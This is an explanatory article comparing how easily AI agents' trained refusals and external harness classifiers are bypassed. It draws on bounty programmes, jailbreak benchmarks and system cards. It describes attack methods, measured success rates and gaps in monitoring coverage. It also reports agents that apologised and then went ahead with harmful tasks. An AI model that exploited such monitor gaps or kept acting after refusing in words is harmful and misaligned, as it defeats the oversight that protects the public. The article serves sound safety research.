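# Which is easier to bypass in AI agents: trained refusals or external classifiers?

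## What are the two layers, and how is the cost of a bypass measured?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It reads files, runs commands, searches the web and sends messages, sometimes for hours, with little human attention between steps. The code around the model, called the harness, feeds it inputs, runs its tool calls and passes on its outputs. The skills that make an agent useful to a network administrator would also help someone break into a network, so the companies that sell these models try to prevent their use for certain work, especially breaking into computer systems and making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

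Developers have two main ways to stop an AI agent from helping with harmful requests. A trained refusal is a habit of declining such requests that the model learned in training and carries in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A harness classifier is a separate detector that can block an input, an output or a tool call regardless of what the model decides. The large providers use both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published just before the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, describes a stack of refusals, system-level classifiers and later offline detection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise treats classifiers as one safeguard alongside others, including safety training and access controls. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a system to give help its safeguards should have blocked. It usually has to get past both layers, so a comparison has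 to begin with the point at which each one acts.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to get into a hospital's patient database and copy the records. The agent's developer, a small software firm, wrote the harness and rents access to the model from a provider that runs it. The harness combines the firm's standing instructions, the user's message and a list of available tools into one input and sends it to the provider.

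An input check reads the prompt before the model writes anything. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's first version, a language model retrained only to judge prompts. They also trained it to block prompts that try to set up a private code for the reply, since a filter on the reply alone could not read it. OpenAI checks input in two stages, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A fast classifier decides only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model sorts the content into a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk part. The developer can add its own filter in front of these checks. In an agent, the checks have far more to read than the user's message, because every tool result comes back to the model as new input.

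If nothing blocks the prompt, the model reads it with the rest of its context and either starts work or declines, which is the trained refusal. The provider trains this behavior into the model, and a developer can influence it with instructions but cannot remove it. A chat model refuses in words, but an agent can also refuse by not making a tool call, perhaps on the thirtieth step, when the files it has opened show whose database it is working on. OpenAI therefore trains its models in partly simulated agent environments, so that they act safely as well as answer safely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a second, stricter refusal boundary in Astra, which OpenAI can switch on for accounts it rates as higher risk.

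While the model writes, each layer of its network produces activations, long lists of numbers that the model normally uses once and discards. An activation classifier, or probe, turns them into a score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to Anthropic's first system, used about the simplest probe there is:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The calculation needs only one weighted sum per token. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the estimate is roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

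The probe is a border case. It reads the model's internals, so only someone who holds the weights can run one, and OpenAI has to train new probes for every model because activation patterns differ between models. An attack that changes how the model represents a request also changes the probe's input. But the weighted sum and cut-off are computed outside the model, so the provider can stop a reply that the model would have finished. Persuading the model to comply does not disable the probe, which is good reason to count it among the harness classifiers, even though it depends on the model's internals in a way that a separate text classifier does not. Anthropic argues that this dependence favours the defender because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking its final output.

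The reply then goes through an output check or an exchange check. An output classifier reads only the model's text and updates its score at every token, so it can cut a reply off in the middle. An exchange classifier judges the same text together with the input that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues moved to the exchange design because a reply written in agreed code words can look innocent without the input that defines them. They then combined the exchange classifier with the probe, and in December 2025 Anthropic trialled the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe checked all traffic and escalated about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier, and the final score weighted the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. OpenAI's newer models also use a second check. When an activation classifier fires, the system pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check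 decides whether the content is harmful, then either resumes the text or stops it for good. A classifier can also trigger a milder response than blocking. When the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 fire, the system falls back to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

In the hospital example, though, the harmful output is a command, so a last check can come after the model writes it and before the harness runs it. The developer controls this step because the harness is the developer's code. The developer can require human approval, forbid whole classes of command or run a reviewer. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, auto-review, can reject agents' commands, and the company tests whether a rejected agent looks for a safer route or tries to get around the reviewer. With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) along with its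 actions. OpenAI built this monitor more for agents that overstep their instructions than for malicious users. The monitor doesn't pause the agent while it checks, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor steps in.

The checks a request faces depend on the product or API it comes through. The Astra monitor covers ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the Responses API, one of OpenAI's two main programming interfaces. It does not cover the other, the Chat Completions API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. When requests through the Responses API have no lasting identifier, the monitor cannot join them into one trajectory or pause the conversation. If the monitor stops a task, ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API ends. An attack that fails in ChatGPT may therefore face different checks in an agent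 that another company built on the same model.

All of this assumes that the provider keeps the model's weights private. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals and disable the monitors around it with little effort, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

### How developers build a refusal and a classifier

Refusal training starts with a model that has learned to continue text and will comply with nearly any request. Developers give it requests that range from clearly harmful to clearly harmless, grade its responses against a written policy, and adjust the weights to make responses with high grades more likely. The harmless requests are important because a model trained only on harmful ones would start refusing requests for help with chemistry homework. For biology, OpenAI uses a mix of invented examples, real traffic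 and hybrids of the two, seeded from threat scenarios.

Developers strengthen trained refusals with adversarial training, in which an attacking model writes jailbreaks and the defended model is trained to refuse them. The defended model might learn to refuse only the kinds of prompts that attacker writes, so OpenAI's fixed test set for Astra takes half its prompts from an attacker that wasn't used to produce the training data. Even after this training, nobody can identify the rule the model follows, because the boundary between what it refuses and what it answers is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry and programming.

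A classifier has a much more readable starting point. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution" that lists, in ordinary language, which kinds of content are forbidden (such as purifying restricted chemicals) and which are permitted (such as explaining household chemicals). A model without safety training (a "helpful-only" model) then generated requests and replies for each category, and software produced more versions by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak styles. The team added machine-written attacks and a large pool of harmless text, then trained a language model on all of this data to predict whether content is harmful.

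Classifiers are difficult to train because the label belongs to the whole exchange, but the classifier has to score it partway through. If two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one then turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in their probe by averaging scores over 16 consecutive tokens and weighting the training penalty towards the places where its harm score is highest. Training then doesn't penalize the probe for scoring the opening as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm, which suits a system where a single alarm ends the reply.

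The classifier outputs a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. For their improved version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while holding false positives under set limits. One limit was half a percentage point of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. Anthropic calls the deliberate over-blocking a "safety margin" and made it wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

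OpenAI trains refusals and classifiers separately "to decorrelate our safeguards", hoping that an input that gets past one will not also get past the other. How often both fail together is a separate question from how often each fails alone.

### Counting what a bypass costs

The most common measure in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result, as the given test defines it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) think the name is misleading, because most published rates are instead the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, under whatever rule the study used to combine several tries at the same request. They examine one published comparison of two automated attacks, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring attack had 392 tries at each request,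 while the other's score was based on a single reply to each.

The effect of repetition is easy to work out. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ = 1%, the probability of at least one success in 100 tries is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. It rises to 95% after 299 tries and 98% after 392, so an attacker who can script a few hundred tries in an afternoon will probably succeed. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test accounts for this by scoring a success for the model only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attempts the attacker is allowed.

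Independence is a strong assumption, and real attacks violate it in both directions. Some requests are much harder to get answered than others. If half of them succeed 2% of the time and half never do, the average is still 1%, but a hundred tries now succeed on only 43% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of this spread in two Llama 2 models, which date from 2023, though the arithmetic still applies. They drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 sampling settings. Average success on a single try stayed near 20% under nearly all the settings. Success within 49 tries rose as the sampling became more random, because more prompts moved from a practically zero chance to a small one. On a different set of 160 prompts, asking one of these models the plain question 50 times succeeded for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study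 had reached 88%, with a different judge of success. A good part of a jailbreak's apparent success may therefore come from repeated tries rather than from the method itself.

By contrast, the formula understates the danger from an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to how the defence behaves, because that attacker's fiftieth try is better than the first.

The number of turns an agent needs helps the defender. A real intrusion takes dozens to hundreds of model turns, and OpenAI argues that an attacker who needs a fresh jailbreak for every turn faces exponentially rising effort. With a 90% chance of getting through each turn, again assuming independence, the chance of getting through fifty in a row is about 0.5%. This is why so much testing looks for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that an attacker can discover once and use on most or all harmful requests in a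 domain without redesign.

That suggests measuring how many expert hours it takes to find a first universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its tester broke one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed over seven hours and a new technique to break the other. This measure is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on who the expert is, and the Institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

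Cunningham and colleagues instead counted serious bypasses per thousand queries, to compare systems that had received different amounts of testing. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each graded by a rubric as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Their final system had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand. With a count this small, finding one more would have doubled the rate.

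The cost of a bypass could also be measured in money or computing time. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and paid out $95,000 in all, mostly for partial ones. But they paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so nobody had much reason to push further. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For Astra, it reports about 200,000 for one measured portion of the work, excluding the attacking models' computation, and says its attackers had become more efficient in the meantime. These totals measure what a defender put into searching. They don't directly measure how much money or computing time an attacker would need to find a first bypass.

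The last measure is how much of the model's ability remains under the attack, since contorted prompts can make a model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally gets 74% right. Under two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tried, it got 32% and 49%. The best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found for GPT-5.6 barely changed the model's performance. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. A jailbreak that greatly weakens the model is much less useful to an attacker than its success rate suggests, so Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks includes what the attacker gains.

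### What an empty search proves

Sometimes testers find nothing, and that result has its own arithmetic. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour of effort. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate still compatible with an empty search, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

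For 3,000 hours, that upper limit is one bypass per 1,000 hours. The search rules out a higher rate, but not a lower one. A thousand hours is about half a working year for one person, which would deter a hobbyist but be little obstacle to a state.

The 3,000 hours come from Sharma and colleagues, who reported that no participant found a universal jailbreak against their first system in more than 3,000 estimated hours. That figure is the conservative end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. At the mean, the bound improves to about one per 1,600 hours.

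The assumption of a constant rate is the weak part. About 183 people actively took part, so even the mean estimate works out to about 26 hours each. We can infer a fair amount from this about what a motivated person achieves in the first week, but much less about what one specialist could achieve in hour 500, after learning how the system behaves over all that time.

### Why the figures rarely line up

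The main tests differ in nearly everything that a comparison would need to hold still.

| Test | Harm domain | What counts as universal | Unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | CBRN weapons | All ten target questions answered, with at least half an unguarded model's detail | Hours estimated from usage logs |
| Cunningham and colleagues | CBRN weapons | All eight target questions answered, at the same level of detail | Queries, and self-reported hours |
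| OpenAI, on GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity and biology | Forbidden output on multiple examples | GPU-hours, for the automated search |
| UK AI Security Institute, on two systems | Biological misuse | A high rate of compliance with harmful requests | Expert hours |

An attack that answered four questions out of eight could pass OpenAI's first screen, but Cunningham and colleagues would not count it as high-risk. The harm domain matters at least as much. Biological misuse is among the best-defended categories, and the UK AI Security Institute found that jailbreaks for other kinds of request were much easier to find, even on the same model.

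Bypass tests differ in which layers they measure. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak evaluations on the model directly, with the production classifiers off, so they measure trained refusal alone. A bounty programme on a guarded system measures refusal and classifiers together, and researchers can't tell which layer stopped a failed attack unless somebody logged it.

Tests also differ in how much access the testers have. In grey-box testing, testers have inside information that ordinary users lack. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-5.6 could read the safety monitor's reasoning and watch classifier labels in real time, while an ordinary attacker learns only that the reply stopped. A bypass should therefore take these testers fewer hours than it would take an outsider. Hour counts are also imprecise. Sharma and colleagues calibrated their log-based estimate on participants' own reports of the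 hours they worked, and warn that it may be too high.

The judge of success, usually another language model, brings in errors of its own. If it recognises a true success with probability TPR and wrongly reports one with probability FPR, then a true success rate of $\alpha$ will on average appear as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge scores the results with 80% accuracy on both. The judge overcounts successful attacks on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. They also reviewed ten prompts about political activities that a widely used test set treats as harmful, and judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case.

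How hard a classifier is to bypass depends heavily on its threshold for flagging. The system that withstood those 3,000 hours refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product. Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers in their comparisons to flag about 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so their bypass rates are for systems that interrupt far less ordinary use. Thresholds also differ between models sold at the same time. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 to trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

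## How easily do jailbreak templates defeat an agent's trained refusal?

The cheapest way past a trained refusal is a jailbreak that somebody else has already written. A jailbreak template is a fixed piece of text that an attacker can wrap around many different harmful requests. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, write any prompt-based jailbreak as a transformation $\mathcal{T}$ that turns a request the model would refuse into one it may answer:

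$$P_{\text{j}} = \mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})$$

With a template, $\mathcal{T}$ is the same for every request. Once someone has found it, reusing it takes about as much effort as pasting a paragraph. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a Russian-speaking criminal bought grey-market access to Claude for $4 and, within three months of posting a jailbreak tutorial, was selling an automated hacking tool built on the jailbroken model.

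The fixed wording also makes a template easier to defend against. Xu and colleagues point out that attacks which reuse the same patterns are easier to detect, and a developer who has a copy of the template can train the next model to refuse it. A template's success rate therefore means little unless we know how old the template and the model are.

### Agents that needed no template

Agents did poorly on AgentHarm, an early test of refusal, even without a jailbreak. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published the benchmark in October 2024. It has 110 malicious tasks (440 counting variations) in 11 categories of harm, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task takes several steps, and the tools are simulated, so the agent cannot hurt anyone. The benchmark records whether the agent refuses and, in a separate harm score, how much of the task it carries out. Harmless versions of the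 tasks show what the agent can do when it has no reason to refuse.

*AgentHarm Benchmark*, a leaderboard that Princeton University's HAL team maintains, has results for six models from 2024.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Harm score on tasks not refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 12% | 92% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 7% | 38% | 27% |
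| o1 | 76% | 14% | 55% | 78% |
| o1-mini | 72% | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 61% | 71% | 74% |

GPT-4o refused fewer than half of the harmful tasks and performed the rest as well as it did the harmless ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Mistral Large 2 did worse, with a harm score of 82.2% on direct requests.

A model can get a low harm score by refusing harmful tasks or by failing at them, so the score can make a weak model look better at refusing than it is. Llama has the lowest score in the table, but Claude refused more often. Llama scored lower because it was bad at using the tools, and it managed only 27% on the harmless tasks. If it had done the tasks it accepted as well as Claude did, its harm score would have been about 18%, so a more capable successor that refused as often would have a much higher harm score.

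GPT-4o accepted 53% of the harmful tasks and scored 83% on them, which accounts for about 44 points of its harm score. The other three points must come from runs that the benchmark counted as refusals. Presumably the agent did part of the work before declining, or declined and carried on anyway.

Jailbreak templates weakened refusals further. *A Survey on Agentic Security* reports that Andriushchenko and colleagues found simple chatbot jailbreaks highly effective against agents too. Scores on accepted tasks suggest that agents usually remain competent once an attacker gets past the refusal. Consistent with this, the jailbreak used on GPT-5.6 barely changed its CyberGym score.

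### The same request in a chat and in a browser

AgentHarm compares harmful tasks with harmless ones, but it does not test whether the same model would refuse the same request in an ordinary conversation. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2024) tests this with 100 harmful requests, each written once for a chatbot and once for an agent that operates a web browser, with as few changes as possible. For example, where the chat version asks for a harmful email, the browser version asks the agent to write the email and send it. About half the tasks involve harmful content, and the other half involve harmful actions, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account.

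The team built 40 imitation websites for 77 of the tasks. The other 23 needed the real internet, so a researcher watched, ready to step in. Each agent had at most ten steps, and first had to complete ten harmless tasks to show that it worked. GPT-4o judged the results, with some false positives and false negatives. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each model attempted.

| Model | Chat, plain request | Browser agent, plain request | Browser agent, plain request or fixed template | Browser agent, any method |
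|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 11 | 11 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 10 | 12 | 75 |
| o1-preview | 4 | 13 | 18 | 66 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 24 | 25 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 22 | 37 | 75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 25 | 48 | 74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 67 | 95 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 74 | 94 | 100 |

Moving GPT-4o from chat to a browser raised the attack success rate by 62 percentage points, and adding the jailbreak template raised it by only 20 more. The template had no effect on Claude 3 Opus. Kumar and colleagues tried only one such template, though, so a better one might have done more.

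The last column is high mainly because some of the researchers rewrote the refused requests by hand, which alone took Opus from 11% to 40% and Llama from 10% to 73%. These rewrites aren't templates, because an attacker needs a new one for each request. So even in 2024, ready-made text got an attacker very little from the models with the firmest refusals, while an hour or two of human effort could get a lot.

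In the logs, some agents also refused in words but continued the task. In one run GPT-4o apologised, declined twice, and then explained which search button it would click next. An agent based on o1-preview declined to answer another person's security question, then looked for a different question it might be able to answer. A chatbot that apologises has usually stopped, but an agent's apology and action are separate outputs, so training that rewards the apology may not change the action. Kumar and colleagues suspect something like this happened.

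A model may refuse a request in chat but comply in a browser because an agent's input is longer. It includes page contents and a history of past actions, while most refusal training uses short prompts. The team tested this by putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens in front of every chat request. Only Gemini became less safe, and only from 5% to 8%. A static page is not much like an agent's own history, so the test doesn't rule out this explanation, but length alone clearly doesn't explain a jump from 12% to 74%. The team's other explanation, that the refusal training contained few examples resembling browser work, fits better.

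Other research groups found the same gap. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes a web agent that complied with 46.6% of malicious tasks, although its underlying model refused all of them in chat. It also describes a study in which wrapping a model in a coding agent multiplied attack success by 1.6 on average.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which predates these agent studies, proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks: "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalization".

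Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to do several things at once. It should continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. Wei and colleagues point to the training of InstructGPT, an ancestor of GPT-4, where the quantity to maximise looks roughly like this:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)]$$

Here $r$ is the grade for reply $y$ to request $x$. The middle term penalises the trained model $\pi$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, and the last term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text $z$. Only the grade concerns safety, and it also covers helpfulness. An attacker can therefore look for a prompt on which refusing would be bad by every standard except safety, for instance by attaching harmless instructions that any normal refusal would break.

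To test this explanation, the team changed only the part of an attack that was supposed to create the conflict. One attack on GPT-4 worked on 22% of harmful prompts, but on only 6% after they replaced its key phrase with a neutral one. Another fell from 25% to zero when they reversed its instructions. Both attacks kept about the same length and shape, so an odd-looking prompt is not enough by itself. In the browser study, Kumar and colleagues got success rates of up to 90% from the Opus agent by writing the opening of the model's reply, which Anthropic's programming interface let customers do. They left this result out of their main comparison because ordinary users couldn't use this method, although developers could.

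Mismatched generalization means that a model's safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the training that made it capable. The model learns to refuse from a much smaller and more uniform set of examples than the text it first learned from. It can therefore understand some harmful requests that it hasn't learned to refuse, such as those in unusual formats or encodings, and it answers them competently. Safety training probably left a similar gap for browser tasks in 2024. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) provides further support for this explanation, reporting that attacks a model resisted individually could succeed in combination.

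Wei and colleagues tried about 30 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 prompts from the developers' own safety tests. Their best fixed combination of tricks worked on 94% of the prompts for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude. On another 317 prompts that they hadn't looked at while designing the attacks, it worked on 93% for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude. An attacker who tried 28 of the methods in turn would have got both models to answer all 32 original prompts.

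A role-play template from a public jailbreak-sharing website worked on 75% of the prompts for GPT-4 and on none for Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless question placed in the same template. Other attacks still worked on Claude, so the training had blocked one family of templates, along with some harmless requests, without fixing the general weakness.

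Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't stop jailbreaks, because competing objectives come from what developers optimise, and because a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, was immune to some encoded requests only because it couldn't read them. The same argument counts against classifiers weaker than the model they guard, because an attacker can write something that the model understands and the classifier doesn't. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model.

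The team acknowledges that all this evidence is indirect, because outsiders could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models. Of the two causes, mismatched generalization should shrink as safety training covers more formats, longer contexts and more agent work. Competing objectives should be harder to eliminate, because a model trained to put refusal above everything else will refuse too much.

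### A refusal depends on the rest of the context

The developer of an agent writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that give the model its role and tone. Most jailbreak tests use a blank or standard one. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of system prompt matters. They prepared attacks against seven open-weight chat models under default conditions, then replayed the same attacks after using the system prompt to give each model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. These prompts were unrelated to safety, and harmful requests without a jailbreak failed under all of them.

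The attacks were much less predictable. One succeeded 2% of the time against the default Llama 2 7B and 58% of the time against the conscientious version. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, the attack succeeded more often under at least one personality than by default. With five personalities to choose from, some of these increases would happen by chance, but a 56-point jump is far too large to be explained that way. Personalities could also make attacks less successful. Another attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% by default to 2% under the personality that lowered it most.

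No personality was safe in general. The conscientious prompt raised the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B by 56 points, but raised a second attack's by only four and a third's not at all. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts like those users share online. From a starting success rate of 14%, the effects ranged from a 10-point drop to a 50-point rise. They traced the differences to the models' internal activations. Earlier research had found a direction in activation space associated with refusal, and a prompt's position along it strongly predicted whether the jailbreak would work. An ordinary instruction about tone can apparently move the model somewhat along that direction before the attacker types anything.

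These were small, mostly old models without tools, so the 58% can't be assumed to hold for a frontier agent. I think the lesson for testing still applies, because every agent product has its own system prompt and fills the context with files and tool results.

 A test on the bare model can miss a weakness that appears only in the finished product.

A single refusal can also hide how close the model came to answering. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and a test normally looks at only one of them. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimate the total probability of all the harmful ones:

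$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y \,\text{harmful}} p(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over replies $y$ of up to $L$ tokens to the prompt $x$. There are too many to list, so the team follows only the most likely branches, which makes the result a conservative estimate. They tested four open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights on 100 harmful requests. When the team always chose the most likely next token, all four models refused every plain request. But the estimated probability of a harmful reply was 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for a Mistral model, so a user who pressed "regenerate" a few times would have been much more likely to get a harmful reply from the Mistral model.

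The team then wrapped the requests in 18 old, known templates and drew 100 replies for each pairing of request and template. For three of the four small open models, every request produced a harmful reply at least once. Each request had 1,800 tries, but repetition explains only a minor part of this result. With the most effective template for each request, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was between 78% and 91% for those three models.

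### Where trained refusals stand now

Results differ for the best commercial models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a cybersecurity jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation. The test runs without the production classifiers and uses a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models.

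| Share of jailbreak prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

The gains in biology are enormous, but the test favours newer models. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on a random 10% of the prompts an attacker writes. If the attacker keeps only the prompts that beat the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one will refuse 90%. OpenAI's attackers targeted several earlier models, so the effect is less extreme here, but it still favours the newer model. OpenAI says it expected the older models to score low for this reason. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary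 on LessWrong, makes the same point by saying that Astra gets to "move last".

The held-out attacker wrote half the prompts and none of the training data, so its prompts test whether Astra merely memorised the style of the attacker it trained against. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts. Even if every failure came from the held-out half, Astra would still have refused 83% of that half, which is good evidence against memorisation. But Astra still had the advantage of moving last, because the held-out attacker was also trying to beat older models.

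GPT-6 Sol is a fairer comparison, since it had the same advantage. Astra beats it by about 12 points on cybersecurity, compared with 32 points over GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, refused 87.5%, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. That doesn't seem to explain Astra's improvement, because Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors in OpenAI's tests.

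Cybersecurity is still Astra's weakest area in the table, and it is where a capable agent can do the most direct damage. About 8.5% of old jailbreak prompts still worked. If an attacker had ten such prompts for the same request, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time. That chance would be lower if the prompts tend to fail together.

OpenAI's multi-turn test better simulates a determined attacker because the attacking models converse with Astra, read its answers and change their approach. Astra has to withstand every attempt in the attacker's budget, so a larger budget can only lower its score. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which OpenAI kept out of training and describes as quite different from the ones it trained with. But *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* notes that Astra's worst-case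 score is still far from 100%, and concludes that anyone determined to jailbreak the model will succeed, though outside monitoring may catch them.

OpenAI runs a separate set of tests for agents that grade the model's actions as well as its final message, so they can catch an agent that apologises but carries out the task anyway. The test conversations resemble difficult cases from real use, including some where the model can act through connected services. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful requests, such as help with fraud or with planning a violent attack, and at not acting on them. These are hard requests rather than jailbreaks, which makes them closer to AgentHarm's plain tasks than to its template attacks. The results suggest that refusal training now covers much more agent work than it did in 2024, which is the remedy implied by the mismatched-generalization account,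 but they don't measure how well an agent's refusal holds up under attack.

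## What have bounty programmes found against classifiers?

OpenAI's tests of Astra's refusals leave out the production classifiers. Most published evidence on how well classifiers resist human attackers comes from bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders to break a guarded model and explain how they did it. Bounty hunters adapt their approach as they go, so the results depend less on which old jailbreaks a developer collected. However, a bounty still tests refusals and classifiers together.

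### The first bounty

Anthropic gave participants in its first classifier bounty access to an unreleased safeguard. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers (people who attack a system at its owner's request) and motivated newcomers. They counted 183 as active, which required sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. These participants spent the 3,000 hours discussed earlier without finding a universal jailbreak.

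The rules helped the attackers in some ways. Participants knew how Anthropic had designed the system. After a first submission, most of them learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more. Someone without scientific training would find it hard to judge their answers without that feedback.

Participants sent in 113 reports. Nine of them got past six of the ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, but only four contained an answer to the hardest. A target that requires an answer to every question is at least as hard as the hardest one, so the choice of one or two questions can decide whether a programme finds a universal jailbreak.

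One report did seem to answer everything, but only because a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a failure of the classifier, which is fair, but the attacker still received the text. A harness classifier depends on the code that acts on its output. A trained refusal doesn't have this weakness, because a model that declines never writes the harmful text.

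Many of the best reports exploited the grading more than they defeated the safeguards. Some participants reworded a question until it looked nearly harmless, and others elicited very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues think these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal templates that work on models without classifiers. By contrast, a pasted paragraph could often defeat the refusals of 2023 and 2024.

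### A week open to everyone

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The classifiers were probably the improved version, which also targeted chemical weapons content. That version had cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test, and it refused only about 0.4 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the unguarded model.

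Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its progress chart also shows 339 people past the first level, so the count probably leaves out everyone who failed that level. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did so on days six and seven.

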